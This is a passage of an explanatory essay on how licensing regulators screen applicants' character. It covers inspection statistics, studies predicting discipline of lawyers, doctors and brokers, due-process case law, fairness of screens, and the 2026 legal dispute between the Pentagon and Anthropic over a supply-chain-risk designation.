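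The regulator should find out what the company used to gain from breaking the rules and whether it still does. The royal commission found that Crown had rewarded staff in its high-roller rooms for encouraging problem gambling. A new code of conduct would do little to stop that if bonuses still depended on how much customers lost. The regulator should ask for the pay formula before and after the change, and work out what a manager would lose by reporting a problem.

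When the company acted also matters. A firm that reports and fixes a fault before anyone else knows gives better evidence of good character than one that reforms a month before its hearing. *Blackstone-owned Crown Resorts found fit to hold Melbourne casino license* reports that Fran Thorn, who chairs the VGCCC, said Crown would show its suitability by how it responded to failures rather than by avoiding them entirely. That seems right, provided the failures are small.

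The remaining evidence is a period of good conduct verified by someone outside the company, which takes a long time to build. In the earlier example, in which one firm in ten was careless, two bad inspections raised the chance that a firm was careless to 80 per cent. Because 70 per cent of careless firms pass an inspection, against 95 per cent of careful ones, each clean inspection multiplies the odds of carelessness by 0.70/0.95, or about 0.74. It takes five clean inspections to bring the chance below half, and twelve to bring it back to one in ten. Twelve quarterly inspections would take three years, longer than Crown had.

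The calculation assumes that the firm stays the same. A real change of owners or incentives justifies starting from a figure below 80 per cent, so the firm needs fewer clean inspections. But inspectors should make some of the visits unannounced, because a company preparing for a decision will behave better than usual.

### Four applicants

The table applies this to four invented companies. Tarn Valley's head of operations swore that an incomplete leak log was complete, which is worse than anything in Kestle's file, although Kestle has more violations. Corran Power is the only electricity supplier on an island, so an immediate refusal would leave the island without power. Redfern Haulage is easy to replace, and it gave a false answer about its ownership, which leaves the regulator little reason to trust the rest of its application. Each company would have a chance to respond to the evidence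 before the decision took effect.

| Applicant | Record | Decision | What would change it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tarn Valley Isotopes | Fairly well-run plant; false sworn statement about two small leaks | Renew for two years; bar the head of operations from signing or supervising; have an outside auditor check the log | Refuse if the owners knew about the false statement |
| Kestle Solvents | Leaking drums, missing tests and repeated gaps in its logs; no sign of lying | Renew for the full term; require groundwater tests and a clean-up bond | Shorten the term if the same gaps appear again |
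| Corran Power | Managers falsified safety tests for three years; the parent has replaced only the president | Grant a two-year interim licence under a special manager who can give orders; prepare a new operator at Corran's expense; let the licence lapse unless Corran proves reform | Transfer the plant sooner if the falsification continues |
| Redfern Haulage | New firm that shares an officer and a phone number with a banned carrier, and denied the link | Refuse; allow a new application after three years if it discloses its owners and pays the old firm's fines | Reconsider at once if records show that the match was a coincidence |

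## Measuring whether the screening works

A regulator learns little about how well it screens from refusing one applicant and renewing another's licence. It never sees how the refused applicant would have behaved, and the other might have behaved well under any regulator. The regulator has to look at a large group of applicants and count both those it wrongly refused and those it wrongly approved.

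### The arithmetic of rare violations

Suppose 1,000 firms apply for a licence and 20 of them would go on to commit a serious violation, a base rate of 2 per cent. The regulator's screen catches 60 per cent of the future violators and wrongly flags 10 per cent of the sound firms. It flags 12 future violators and 98 sound firms, so only about 11 per cent of the flagged firms are future violators.

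Of the 890 firms that passed, only 8, or 0.9 per cent, are violators. A flagged firm is about twelve times as likely to be a violator as one that passed, which is a good reason to inspect the flagged firms first, but not to refuse them all.

The regulator also should not judge the screen by how many firms it classifies correctly. This screen classifies 894 firms correctly, by flagging 12 violators and passing 882 sound firms. A regulator that passed every firm would classify 980 correctly but catch no violators.

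If a screen catches a share s of violators and wrongly flags a share f of sound firms, and the base rate is b, the share of flagged firms that are violators is

sb ÷ (sb + f(1 − b))

In the table, s stays at 60 per cent and f at 10 per cent, and only the base rate changes. The last column shows how many times worse a violation must be than the loss of a sound firm for refusing every flagged firm to break even.

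| Base rate | Violators flagged per 1,000 | Sound firms flagged per 1,000 | Violators as share of flagged | Break-even ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2% | 1.2 | 99.8 | 1.2% | 83 |
| 2% | 12 | 98 | 10.9% | 8.2 |
| 10% | 60 | 90 | 40% | 1.5 |
| 20% | 120 | 80 | 60% | 0.7 |

The same screen is a nearly worthless ground for refusal at the base rate in the top row of the table, and quite a good one at the base rate in the bottom row. A regulator that borrows a screen from another industry therefore needs to know the base rate in both industries.

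The cost of missing a violator matters just as much. If losing a sound firm costs the public $5 million, refusing all 110 flagged firms at the 2 per cent base rate costs $490 million, because 98 of them are sound, and prevents 12 violations. Refusal is worthwhile only if a violation costs more than about $41 million. If the regulator instead spends $20,000 on extra inspections at each flagged firm, and these prevent half of the 12 violations, the inspections cost $2.2 million and are worthwhile if a violation costs more than about $370,000.

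A regulator with money to improve the screen could try to flag fewer sound firms or catch more violators. Suppose 20 of 1,000 firms are violators, and the screen flags 60 per cent of violators and 10 per cent of sound firms. Halving the false flags to 5 per cent would spare 49 sound firms and raise the share of violators among flagged firms from 11 to 20 per cent. Catching 90 per cent of violators would raise that share only to 16 per cent, but it would catch six more violators. If the regulator refuses every flagged firm, catching the extra six is better whenever a violation is more than about eight times as harmful as a wrong refusal.

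All this assumes that the regulator knows how many violators its screen catches. Researchers have tried to measure this for lawyers, doctors and brokers.

### Bar applicants

Every American state checks the character of people who want to practise law. The most careful test of whether these checks predict later discipline is a study of Connecticut lawyers by Leslie Levin, Christine Zozula and Peter Siegelman, which Levin (2015) describes in *The Folly of Expecting Evil*. The researchers identified all 152 lawyers who joined the state's bar from 1989 to 1992 and had received professional discipline by 2009. They found the application files of 145 of them and compared these with the files of 1,198 randomly chosen colleagues who had never been disciplined.

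Among lawyers who were later disciplined, 23.8 per cent had reported delinquent credit accounts, against 7.2 per cent of the others. For criminal convictions, the figures were 5.6 and 2.1 per cent. After the researchers adjusted for other factors, a delinquent account raised the probability of discipline by about 2.7 percentage points, and being male raised it by 2.5. A conviction raised it by 1.1 points, but that result could have been due to chance.

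The researchers then put all the information into one statistical model and predicted discipline for any lawyer whose estimated chance of it was above 50 per cent. The model flagged 2 of the 145 disciplined lawyers and none of the other 1,198. Levin concluded that the states should keep the character inquiry only in a shortened form.

The 50 per cent cut-off is very demanding, though, because only about 2.4 per cent of Connecticut lawyers admitted in those years were disciplined. A factor would have to be extremely predictive to raise anyone's chance of discipline above half. A regulator deciding whom to watch would want to know how many of the disciplined lawyers were in the riskiest tenth or fifth, which the figure of 2 out of 145 doesn't show.

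Among 1,000 applicants, about 24 would later face discipline. Going by the credit figures, a screen that flagged delinquent accounts would catch roughly 6 of them and flag about 70 others, so about 7.5 per cent of those flagged would later be disciplined. That is three times the base rate, but too low to justify refusing anyone. *A Study of the Relationship Between Bar Admissions Data and Subsequent Lawyer Discipline*, the research team's summary for the Law School Admission Council, makes the same point about a factor that doubles the risk. The team doubts that any regulator would be comfortable refusing an applicant with a 5 per cent chance of later discipline.

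The Connecticut sample overstates how often lawyers were disciplined, because the researchers included almost every disciplined lawyer but only about a fifth of the rest. Of the 29 lawyers in the sample who had reported a mental health diagnosis or treatment, 6 (21 per cent) were later disciplined. In the whole population, the figure was about 5 per cent.

The study also tested only what applicants disclosed. None of the files mentioned academic misconduct, although many students admit in surveys to cheating. Only about 1 per cent of applicants reported substance dependency or treatment, while about 3.8 per cent of law students in roughly the same period said they drank alcohol every day. A fuller record might predict discipline better, though Levin doubted it could ever justify refusing a particular person, because so few lawyers face discipline.

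There has been little other research. An earlier Minnesota study of 52 disciplined lawyers concluded that applicants with problem histories were four times as likely to commit misconduct, but one of its two researchers later said the study was not scientific and had a very small sample. In 2021, TaxProf Blog's *Does the Bar Exam Protect the Public* still listed the overlap between applicants with questionable character and lawyers who later face discipline as a subject for future research.

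### Medical students

Medical schools hold better records than the bar does, because teachers write down what they see students do. *Disciplinary Action by Medical Boards and Prior Behavior in Medical School* (Papadakis, Teherani and colleagues, 2005) compared 235 graduates of three American medical schools whom state boards had disciplined between 1990 and 2003 with 469 graduates of the same schools, from about the same years, who had no disciplinary record. Assistants collected criticisms of the students' behaviour from old files without knowing which students had later been disciplined.

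The disciplined doctors had three times the odds of having a record of unprofessional behaviour (95 per cent confidence interval 1.9 to 4.8). Poor grades and low admission-test scores were more weakly associated with later discipline. Severe irresponsibility, such as repeatedly failing to turn up at clinic, had an odds ratio of 8.5, but its interval of 1.8 to 40.1 means the true figure could be much lower.

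LeBlanc (2007), in *Early Evidence of Unprofessional Behavior Found in Medical Student Records*, argued that the original study can't show that badly behaved students are three times as likely to face discipline, because it began with disciplined doctors and looked back at their student days. He was right that the study can't give a student's actual chance of discipline, because the researchers chose how many disciplined doctors to include. But he was too strict about the ratio. An odds ratio is the same whether one starts from student behavior or from later discipline, and when an outcome is rare it is close to the ratio of the risks. Students with bad records probably were about three times as likely to face discipline later.

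Even if a record of unprofessional behaviour in medical school triples a doctor's risk of later discipline, the risk remains small. Going by the published figures, about 39 per cent of the disciplined doctors had such a record, as did about half that share of the others. If 2 per cent of graduates eventually face discipline, then among 1,000 students the record would flag about 8 of the 20 future offenders and nearly 200 other people. A school that expelled everyone flagged would lose about 25 doctors who would never have been disciplined for each one who would.

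Later research by Papadakis's group found the same pattern. Levin reports that trainee doctors in internal medicine with low ratings for professionalism, or low scores on their certification exam, had nearly twice the usual chance of being disciplined. But most of them were never disciplined, and the researchers called poor conduct "a weak signal for the rare event of disciplinary action".

A newer review, *Characteristics, Predictors and Reasons for Regulatory Body Disciplinary Action in Health Care*, covers studies from 1990 to 2020. Most are observational, 64 per cent concern doctors and 53 per cent come from the United States. *What Can State Medical Boards Do to Effectively Address Serious Ethical Violations?* recommends that boards ask applicants about discipline during their training and use the answers to monitor some doctors more closely. Monitoring is a better use of this evidence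 than refusing a licence, because a sound doctor who is wrongly flagged loses some privacy and time but not a career.

### Brokers and financial advisers

Finance offers far more data. Mark Egan, Gregor Matvos and Amit Seru compiled the disciplinary records of 1.2 million American financial advisers from 2005 to 2015. According to PLANADVISER's *Many Advisers With Misconduct Records Are Reemployed*, 7 per cent had misconduct records, and a third of those were repeat offenders. Half of the advisers with records lost their jobs, but 44 per cent found new ones within a year. The team also found that prior offenders were more than five times as likely as the average broker to commit new misconduct (cited in Honigsberg and Jacob, 2021).

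In *Do Investors Have Valuable Information About Brokers?* (2015), FINRA economists Qureshi and Sokobin tried to predict which brokers would harm customers, using the histories that FINRA publishes on its BrokerCheck website. They followed 181,133 brokers who first registered in 2000 or later and probably dealt with the public. For each year up to 2013, they estimated each broker's chance of causing harm from what BrokerCheck would have shown the year before. They counted harm when a customer's complaint led to an award or to a settlement above $10,000, a threshold that later rose to $15,000.

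Cases of harm to investors were rare, with 2,656 in about a million broker-years, or 0.26 per cent a year. The fifth of broker-years that the model rated riskiest contained 55.5 per cent of them, and the fifth it rated safest contained 3.8 per cent. An investor who avoided every broker with an above-average estimated risk would avoid 71.1 per cent of the harmful cases, but also 33 per cent of the harmless ones, or about 176 harmless cases for each harmful one.

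The researchers tested the model on brokers they had left out when fitting it, and it did almost as well. But those brokers worked in the same years as the others, so the test can't show whether the model would work in a different market. The researchers also offered this test as a response to the problem of undetected harm, but it can't solve that problem because they measured harm the same way in both groups. The model also had no information on how many clients each broker had. Brokers with long careers or a second registration as investment advisers had higher risk scores, and some of them may simply have served more people.

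McCann, Qin and Yan (2016), who work for the securities litigation consultancy SLCG, were much harsher. They called BrokerCheck "worthless in its current hobbled form", although they thought FINRA could easily improve it. They said the FINRA economists, Qureshi and Sokobin, had excluded 85 per cent of brokers, including those most likely to offend. Qureshi and Sokobin wanted brokers whose whole careers they could follow, but this left out everyone who registered before 2000, so the results may not apply to older brokers. Both sides had an interest in the answer, as FINRA runs BrokerCheck and SLCG works on disputes with brokers.

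The most useful result for licensing is that the records of a broker's co-workers help predict harm. When Qureshi and Sokobin added the rate of past harm among co-workers, the share of harm in the riskiest fifth of brokers rose from 55.5 to 58.9 per cent, and false flags fell slightly. Adding old bankruptcies that the website no longer showed made no real difference, and adding exam results generally made the predictions worse. These results support looking at the firm as well as the person, and they caution against asking applicants for more information just because it is available.

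### Why finance predicts better

Much of the gap between the 2 out of 145 lawyers and the 71 per cent of harm to investors comes from the cut-offs, so it does not show that brokers are far more predictable. Harm occurred in only 0.26 per cent of broker-years, so the FINRA model would probably have flagged almost nobody if its cut-off had been an estimated chance above 50 per cent. Flagging the riskiest fifth of broker-years caught 2.8 times as much harm as flagging a fifth at random would have. A delinquent credit account on a bar application did 3.1 times as well as chance, though a high ratio is easier to achieve when fewer people are flagged.

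Finance still has advantages for screening, the best being that past conduct is the same kind of conduct the regulator wants to predict. A broker who has cheated customers has shown what he does with their money, while a bar applicant has never had a client. A regulator should therefore give a track record more weight at renewal than at a first application, unless the applicant has run a similar business before. Even then, checking track records will miss most of the trouble if most of it comes from newcomers, as GAO's flag for reincarnated trucking firms missed most of the new carriers that later had severe crashes.

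The FINRA model also predicted only a year ahead, using a record that brokers and firms had to update within about 30 days of any change. In Connecticut, an average of 10.7 years passed between a lawyer's admission and the complaint that led to discipline. Levin cites research that lawyers' firms, clients and colleagues strongly affect their conduct in practice, and the examiners could not have known about these influences at admission. A regulator can address this by repeating the screening at intervals.

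Customers who lose money have a strong reason to complain, but clients often can't tell that a lawyer has overbilled them, and discipline authorities miss or ignore much of lawyers' misconduct. If many of the Connecticut lawyers who had no discipline record were undetected offenders, the study would understate how well the character inquiry works.

### Prediction, deterrence and discouragement

A screen that predicts violations well prevents none if nobody acts on its results, while one that predicts badly can still prevent many. Suppose that 20 of every 1,000 firms committed a serious violation before a regulator started screening. Afterwards, 5 of those 20 don't apply because they expect a refusal, 4 apply but comply because they could now lose their licence over a bad record, 3 are refused, and 8 get a licence and commit a violation. Screening has prevented 12 violations. A prediction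 study would cover only licensed firms, and would show that the screen had missed every violator among them. It would also leave out any sound firms that the paperwork had deterred from applying.

Each of these effects needs a different test. To find out whether refusals were right, the regulator has to learn what the refused applicants would have done if approved. Illinois refused to admit Matthew Hale, a white supremacist, to the bar, and a court later sentenced him to 40 years in prison for trying to have a federal judge killed. The refusal looks wise, but Levin points out that nobody can know whether Hale would have committed the crime if he had been admitted.

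Regulators can sometimes track refused applicants who get a licence elsewhere or later. Ohio refused 47 bar applicants on character grounds between 1993 and 2005. It permanently barred only 12 of them, and some of the others reapplied and were admitted. In Connecticut, three people withdrew their applications when examiners asked them to attend a hearing, and all three already belonged to another state's bar or joined one later. These numbers are too small to prove much, but a national register could pool cases from different states. In fields where a mistake does little harm, a regulator could also license a random half of its borderline applicants under supervision.

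Deterrence is easier to study because it affects firms that the regulator can see. Suppose one state starts counting past crashes when it renews trucking licences, and severe crashes fall from 30 to 21 a year per 1,000 firms. In a neighbouring state with no such rule, they fall from 28 to 25. This suggests that the rate would have fallen by 3 without the rule, and that the rule accounts for the other 6. The estimate assumes that the two states would otherwise have followed the same trend. It will be too high if the worst firms moved to the neighbouring state and raised the crash rate there.

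This before-and-after comparison works best with an outcome whose count doesn't depend on the amount of inspection. New rules often come with more inspectors, who find more violations, so a successful rule can look like a failure. Florida, for example, lets some bar applicants practise under monitoring, mainly people with a history of addiction or mental illness. Of the 44 it admitted conditionally in 1998 and 1999, 10 were later disciplined, a far higher rate than Connecticut's. The examiners may have identified the right people, but monitoring also made misconduct easier to spot, and in some cases the offence was missing a drug test even though the lawyer was sober.

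If renewal dates are staggered, the regulator can also compare firms whose licences expire next year with firms whose licences have eight years left. If screening deters violations, the first group should commit fewer of them once the regulator announces that violations will count at renewal. The difference might last only until the renewal, so the regulator should repeat the comparison a year later.

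Published scores allow another comparison, between plants just above and just below a cutoff. Under California's hazardous-waste formula, a plant that scores 19.5 keeps an acceptable rating and one that scores 20.5 doesn't, though they are probably much alike. If the plants just above the cutoff later do better than those just below, the extra scrutiny probably caused the difference. This inference is unreliable if firms can influence which side they land on. They may be able to, since Safety-Kleen's appeal cut its score by 2.5 points, and a cluster of firms just under the cutoff would be a sign of it. The method also can't measure effects on very good or very bad firms, or any deterrence that affects firms on both sides equally.

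Comparing firms just above and just below a threshold also requires many firms. If 10 per cent of plants just below the threshold commit a violation each year and scrutiny halves that rate above it, the regulator needs about 430 plants on each side for an 80 per cent chance of detecting the difference. California scored only 78 plants. There are more brokerage firms, so FINRA's restricted-firm thresholds are a better place to try the comparison. Even then, estimating the effect of the whole system would require combining the threshold evidence with something like the Clean Air Act simulations.

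Regulators should inspect some firms at random to find violators the screen missed. If inspectors visit only flagged firms, they will find violations only there, and the screen will appear to have missed none. Honigsberg and Jacob note that regulators use brokers' disciplinary history to decide which brokerage firms to inspect, so past discipline partly determines which later violations are found and recorded. When violations are rare, many random inspections are needed. In the first example, 8 of the 890 firms that passed were violators. If the regulator audited one in ten of those firms, it would have a 43 per cent chance of finding no violators and might conclude that its screen was perfect.

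To measure whether the screening questions discourage applicants, the regulator can count how many firms abandon an application before and after it introduces them. If another agency holds records on those firms, the regulator can check whether the ones that gave up had worse histories than the ones that continued. Without that check, a drop in completed applications could mean that screening is keeping out dishonest firms or small firms without lawyers.

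### Fields with very few firms

None of these methods works when an industry has only five or ten firms. Suppose five developers of a dangerous technology each operate for ten years without a serious violation, for a total of 50 developer-years. If each developer's true chance of a violation is r a year, the chance of seeing none is (1 − r)⁵⁰. This falls to 5 per cent when r is about 5.8 per cent, so the 95 per cent upper bound on the risk is still about 6 per cent a year. Dividing 3 by the number of developer-years gives roughly the same bound.

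At that upper bound, the chance that at least one of the five developers commits a serious violation would be 26 per cent each year. Lowering the bound to 1 per cent would take about 300 developer-years, or 60 years with five firms.

The real position is worse, because the calculation assumes each year is an independent draw with the same risk. Developers keep their habits from one year to the next, so a regulator learns less from watching one firm for ten years than from watching ten firms for one year each. The technology may also become more dangerous. If the regulator notices only half of all violations, the upper bound doubles to about 12 per cent.

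A clean record is even weaker evidence about the regulator's own screening. Suppose each developer's risk is 4 per cent a year without screening and 2 per cent with it. The chance of 50 clean developer-years is then 13 per cent without screening and 36 per cent with it, so a clean record multiplies the odds that the screening works by only 2.8. A regulator that began with even odds would be 74 per cent confident after ten years in which nothing went wrong.

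Near misses are more common than disasters, so the regulator has something to count. But the firm decides which ones to write down. The regulator can estimate how many are missing from the log by having auditors look for near misses independently. Suppose a firm's log lists 40 near misses, and auditors working from alarm data and interviews find 20, of which 10 are in the log. The firm seems to record about half of its near misses, which gives an estimated total of about 80. The true total is probably higher, because obvious events are more likely to appear on both lists. The regulator should compare this recording rate across firms and over time.

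Near misses are useful for judging the screen only if they share causes with disasters, and the regulator can't test that in its own field. It can identify the kinds of near miss that came before accidents in a neighbouring field with more accidents, then check whether firms that passed the screen had fewer near misses of those kinds.

Even when there are few firms to study, a regulator can audit the many statements they make. One application for a complex licence may contain several hundred factual claims about owners, staff numbers, test dates and past penalties. If the regulator checks 300 of them at random and finds none false, it can be 95 per cent confident that no more than about 1 per cent are false. But a firm may lie only about the one fact that would lead to a refusal, so the regulator should also check every claim that could change its decision.

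Some evidence suggests that false or incomplete disclosures predict trouble. Levin cites studies of police officers in which omissions and inconsistencies in recruits' accounts of their backgrounds distinguished the officers who were later disciplined from those who never were. Checking disclosures needn't be very expensive. Qureshi and Sokobin report that FINRA had begun searching public financial records for everyone it registers, because firms and brokers supply most of the information themselves.

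A regulator can use planted test cases to measure how well its own staff detect problems. Someone outside the licensing office writes fictitious applications with known defects, such as a nominee owner whose brother guaranteed the loan, and slips them in among the real ones. If reviewers catch 14 out of 20, the catch rate is 70 per cent, with a 95 per cent confidence interval from about 46 to 88 per cent. Some of the fictitious applications should be clean, because reviewers could catch every bad one by flagging everything. The test can't measure how well reviewers spot tricks that the case writers haven't thought of, so the writers should include people who have investigated real frauds.

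The regulator can also plant cases inside a licensed firm. At North Anna, the engineer who heard about the fault told no one above him. A regulator could test for this weakness by having an outside expert give a junior engineer a worrying but fictitious finding and timing how long it takes to reach the officer who signs the firm's filings. The firm should agree to such tests in advance without knowing when they will happen, and the finding should not be one that would lead anyone to shut down equipment before learning it was a test.

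## Checking whether the screening is fair

A screen can predict violations reasonably well and still be unfair to applicants. A reviewer can pull a sample of files and check whether each applicant knew in advance what would count and had a real chance to respond before the decision. She can then compare similar files to see whether the regulator treated them alike and whether the consequences were in proportion to the conduct. She can also work out which kinds of applicant bear most of the mistakes.

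American courts enforce some of this as due process, the constitutional rule that government must act fairly before it takes away someone's liberty or property. The leading character cases concern lawyers, whom every state screens. During the Cold War, examiners often asked them about their political views.

### Inferring bad character

In December 1953, Rudolph Schware applied to take the New Mexico bar examination. He disclosed that he had used false names in the 1930s and that police had arrested him several times before 1940. The examiners also knew that he had once been a Communist. They refused to let him take the examination and did not explain why until he asked for a hearing.

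Schware answered each item. He had called himself Rudolph Di Caprio to get jobs from employers who discriminated against Jews, and to organise a glove factory where most workers were Italian. Police had arrested him at least twice during the 1934 dock strikes in California, when they were jailing strikers in large numbers, but prosecutors never charged him. In 1940 he was charged with recruiting volunteers for the Spanish Civil War, but prosecutors dropped the charges before trial. He left the Communist Party that year. His rabbi and a local attorney vouched for him, and the examiners called no witnesses.

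In 1957 the U.S. Supreme Court ruled for Schware. The Court held that a state may require good character, but that any qualification must have "a rational connection with the applicant's fitness" for the work. It gave the arrests almost no weight, since an arrest shows only that somebody probably suspected the person of an offence. It also noted that nothing in the previous fifteen years reflected badly on him.

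New Mexico argued that the false names, the arrests and the party membership justified refusal together even if none did alone, and the justices rejected that too. In any scoring formula, weak evidence can add up, as two bad inspections do, but only if each item is evidence of something. A formula that gave Schware a few points for each arrest would have led to a refusal by adding up items that proved very little.

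On the same day, the U.S. Supreme Court decided the case of Raphael Konigsberg, whom California had refused to admit to the bar. Forty-two people had testified to his good character. The state's evidence against him was an ex-Communist's recollection that he attended party meetings in 1941, editorials in which he criticised the Korean War and other policies, and his refusal to answer questions about his politics. The court held that none of this could rationally support a finding of bad character. Justice Black called the phrase "good moral character" "unusually ambiguous", and warned that a qualification so easily adapted to personal views could become "a dangerous instrument" for arbitrary refusals.

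California held new hearings for Konigsberg, warned him that silence could cost him admission to the bar, and refused him again when he would not say whether he had been a Communist. This time it said he had obstructed its investigation. The U.S. Supreme Court upheld the refusal in 1961. The majority reasoned that applicants must prove their good character, so a state may turn away someone who won't fill a relevant gap in the evidence. Justice Black dissented, pointing out that the committee had produced no new evidence against Konigsberg's character.

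The 1961 rule makes sense for questions about who owns the company, since a regulator could hardly screen applicants who were free not to answer them. But it makes the 1957 protection much weaker, because an examiner who may not treat silence about politics as evidence of bad character can get the same result by calling it a failure to cooperate. To protect applicants, the regulator should limit its questions, publish them in advance, and be able to explain how each one is relevant to the duties of the licence.

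These cases also set a low standard, because the judges asked only whether the refusal had some rational basis. The D.C. Circuit later thought it rational to infer from a broadcaster's sex crimes that he might deceive the FCC. A refusal can therefore be constitutional even if it rests on a poor prediction.

### Seeing the evidence

In 1936 an accountant named Willner passed the New York bar examinations, but a committee of lawyers then declined to certify his character. It declined again in 1950 after a second review. The committee questioned him at several hearings but never told him its reasons. He said it once showed him a hostile letter from another attorney and promised to let him confront the writer, but never did. He also claimed that a lawyer he had fought in court was working against him with members of the committee.

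In *Willner v. Committee on Character and Fitness* (1963), the U.S. Supreme Court ruled for Willner, twenty-seven years after he passed the bar exams. It held that he was entitled to notice of the grounds for his rejection and a hearing on them. It added that due process often requires letting people confront and cross-examine those whose word deprives them of their livelihood. Three justices wrote separately that cross-examination is not automatic, but that the applicant must learn the nature of the evidence and have an adequate chance to rebut it.

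The court cited New Jersey's procedure, which seems inexpensive, as a contrast. A committee there had to warn an applicant that it planned an adverse report and give him at least five days to ask for a hearing. The hearing was private and fully transcribed, and the applicant received the committee's findings and could petition the court.

Letting a company confront a witness is harder when the witness is an employee who reported it. If Tarn Valley Isotopes, the fictional processor of radioactive material, could always demand the name of whoever reported the missing leaks, fewer people would report them. A workable compromise is to give the company the substance of the allegation, let an independent officer question the witness in private, and not base a decision on her word alone. Often the regulator can avoid the problem by using her report to find documents and relying on those instead.

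National security makes secrecy more tempting. In *Greene v. McElroy*, an aeronautical engineer lost his security clearance without a chance to cross-examine his accusers. The U.S. Supreme Court held that the government could not take away his profession this way without explicit authorisation from the President or Congress. The Court did not say whether such authorisation would have been enough, so the wording of a screening statute is very important.

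### Due process for AI licences

*Governing AI R&D* (Mark and Scher, 2025) examines how these rules would apply if the United States licensed the release of advanced AI models. Both authors favour restricting dangerous models, and Scher works at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which studies catastrophic risks from AI. They expect courts to require notice, a hearing and an impartial decision-maker, at least before the government terminates a licence. Under a 1976 Supreme Court test, judges would weigh the company's interest, the risk of a mistaken decision, how far extra procedure would reduce that risk, and the burden of that procedure on the government.

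Suppose, as a rough example, that suspending a model by mistake would cost its developer $400 million, and that holding a three-day hearing before the suspension would cut the chance of such a mistake from 20 to 10 per cent. The hearing then saves an expected $40 million. If leaving the model available for those three days carries a 1 in 1,000 chance of $10 billion in damage, the expected cost of the delay is $10 million, and the hearing should come first. If the chance is 1 in 100, the expected cost is $100 million, and the government should suspend the model and hold the hearing afterwards. Courts don't do this arithmetic, but they have let officials act before a hearing in emergencies, for example to seize diseased food, and Mark and Scher expect them to do the same for a dangerous model.

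The difficulty is that the official who wants to skip the hearing is usually the one who estimates the danger. Mark and Scher say the government would need evidence of an impending emergency. A statute could reinforce this requirement by making an emergency suspension expire after, say, fourteen days unless an independent officer hears both sides and extends it.

Mark and Scher also want the law to define exactly what a licence entitles a developer to expect, and suggest that licences should lapse without timely renewal. They rely on the case of a professor with a one-year contract, whose university could let him go without a hearing or a reason because he had no claim to a second year. Their approach would spare the regulator some litigation, but it would weaken applicants' right to respond at renewal, when their track record is most useful and they have the most to respond to. A developer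 could also point out that Willner won a hearing even though he had never held a licence.

A developer might also claim that the regulator had singled it out. The Supreme Court allowed such a claim when an Illinois village demanded a 33-foot strip of land from one owner before connecting her water supply, but only 15 feet from her neighbours. Mark and Scher think AI developers would rarely win this way if the regulator applies clear standards and documents each firm's failures. They are probably right, but there are so few developers that a regulator can nearly always point to some difference between them, so such claims will miss much of the favouritism they are meant to catch.

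### Who bears the errors

Schware's arrests were better evidence of how the San Pedro police behaved than of his character. Any screen that uses criminal records has a similar problem, because the records depend partly on whom the police stop and charge.

Suppose two groups of 1,000 people apply for a licence, and 20 in each group would go on to commit a serious violation. In the first group, 10 per cent of the 980 sound applicants and 20 per cent of the future violators have a conviction. The second group lives where police are more active, so both percentages are double. If the regulator refuses everyone with a conviction, it turns away 98 sound applicants from the first group and 196 from the second, even though the groups are equally risky.

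The screen looks unbiased by another measure, because about 4 per cent of the people it flags in each group are future violators. A conviction is therefore equally predictive in both groups, but a sound applicant from the second group is twice as likely to be refused. Equal predictive value and equal refusal rates for sound applicants are both reasonable meanings of "fair", and no cut-off would achieve both here. The regulator doesn't need to choose between them. It should stop using the rule as a ground for refusal, because about 96 per cent of the people it excludes are sound.

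Over the past decade, many American states have narrowed the bars on people with criminal records, usually by requiring a conviction to relate directly to the job. Some also let people find out before they pay for training whether their record would disqualify them. Requiring a direct relation to the job removes most convictions from consideration, so applicants from heavily policed areas lose less, but it can't remove the disparity among the convictions that still count.

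The same thing happens to firms when a regulator ignores how often inspectors visit. If each inspection has a 10 per cent chance of finding a violation, a firm visited twelve times has a 34 per cent chance of at least two violations on its record, while an equally careful firm visited three times has about a 3 per cent chance.

Newcomers have the opposite problem, because they have no record to show. If the regulator demands five clean years, nobody new can enter. If it treats an empty file as a clean one, a firm can improve its standing by closing and starting again. A better approach is to blend the firm's own record with the industry's average, for example by adding ten imaginary inspections at the average rate to each file. If inspectors find violations on 10 per cent of visits across the industry, the imaginary inspections include one violation, and a newcomer's estimated rate is 10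 per cent. A firm with thirty clean inspections has a rate of (0 + 1) ÷ (30 + 10), or 2.5 per cent, and one with two violations in four has (2 + 1) ÷ (4 + 10), or about 21 per cent. The choice of ten is a judgement, and a larger number would make a firm's rate change more slowly with each real inspection.

Paperwork costs small firms more per employee. If tracing every owner and listing every violation costs $60,000 in legal and accounting fees, that is $1,500 per employee at Kestle Solvents, the invented waste company with forty employees, and $15 per employee at a firm with 4,000. Exempting small firms would be a mistake where a small firm can do great harm, and it would encourage large firms to apply through small subsidiaries. The regulator can reduce the cost by filling in the information the government already has and asking the applicant to correct it.

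### The Pentagon and Anthropic

Refusing a licence for political reasons is the worst failure of fairness, and it is hard to prove because an official with discretion can usually cite a respectable reason. In two disputes in 2026, US officials judged whether they could trust Anthropic, which develops the Claude AI models, with heavy consequences for the company. Neither was strictly a licensing case, and in the first the government was a customer.

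The US military has used Claude since 2024, according to The Volokh Conspiracy's *D.C. Circuit Declines to Stay Department of War's "Supply-Chain Risk" Designation* (2026). In January 2026 the Department of Defense, recently restyled the Department of War, asked to use Claude for "all lawful purposes", according to WFMD, and Anthropic refused two uses, domestic surveillance and lethal autonomous weapons. Anthropic held that Claude was not ready for safe use in fully autonomous weapons or the mass surveillance of Americans, according to the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Anthropic vs DoW preliminary injunction ruling*. A Pentagon spokesman said the department had no interest in either use.

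On 27 February President Trump, who had called Anthropic a "radical left, woke company", told every federal agency to stop using its products, with a six-month phase-out for some, as reported in Fox News' *US military confirms use of 'advanced AI tools' in Iran conflict*. On 3 March Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth designated the company a supply chain risk under two statutes. The government also banned defence contractors from doing any business with Anthropic, including business unrelated to the military.

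The government's argument doesn't depend on wanting to do either of the things Anthropic ruled out. In *AFPI Responds to Federal Court's Ruling*, a statement from the conservative America First Policy Institute, Thayer (2026) accepts that a company may criticise the government and decline its business. He objects to a supplier of critical technology keeping control over lawful military uses, because commanders can't plan around a tool that might stop working. Law360's *Anthropic Urges DC Circ. To Revisit Defense Supply Risk Ban* reports Anthropic's reply that American companies now risk punishment for refusing Pentagon demands.

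Each statute led to a separate lawsuit, and Anthropic won one and lost the other.

| | California district court, 27 August | D.C. Circuit, 25 September |
|---|---|---|
| Statute | 10 U.S.C. § 3252 | 41 U.S.C. § 4713 |
| Who must pose the risk | An "adversary" | "Any person" |
| Bad motive required | Yes | No, though one judge dissented |
| Why the department acted | Retaliation for public statements | Failure to agree a contract term |
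| Result | Designation blocked permanently | Designation stands |

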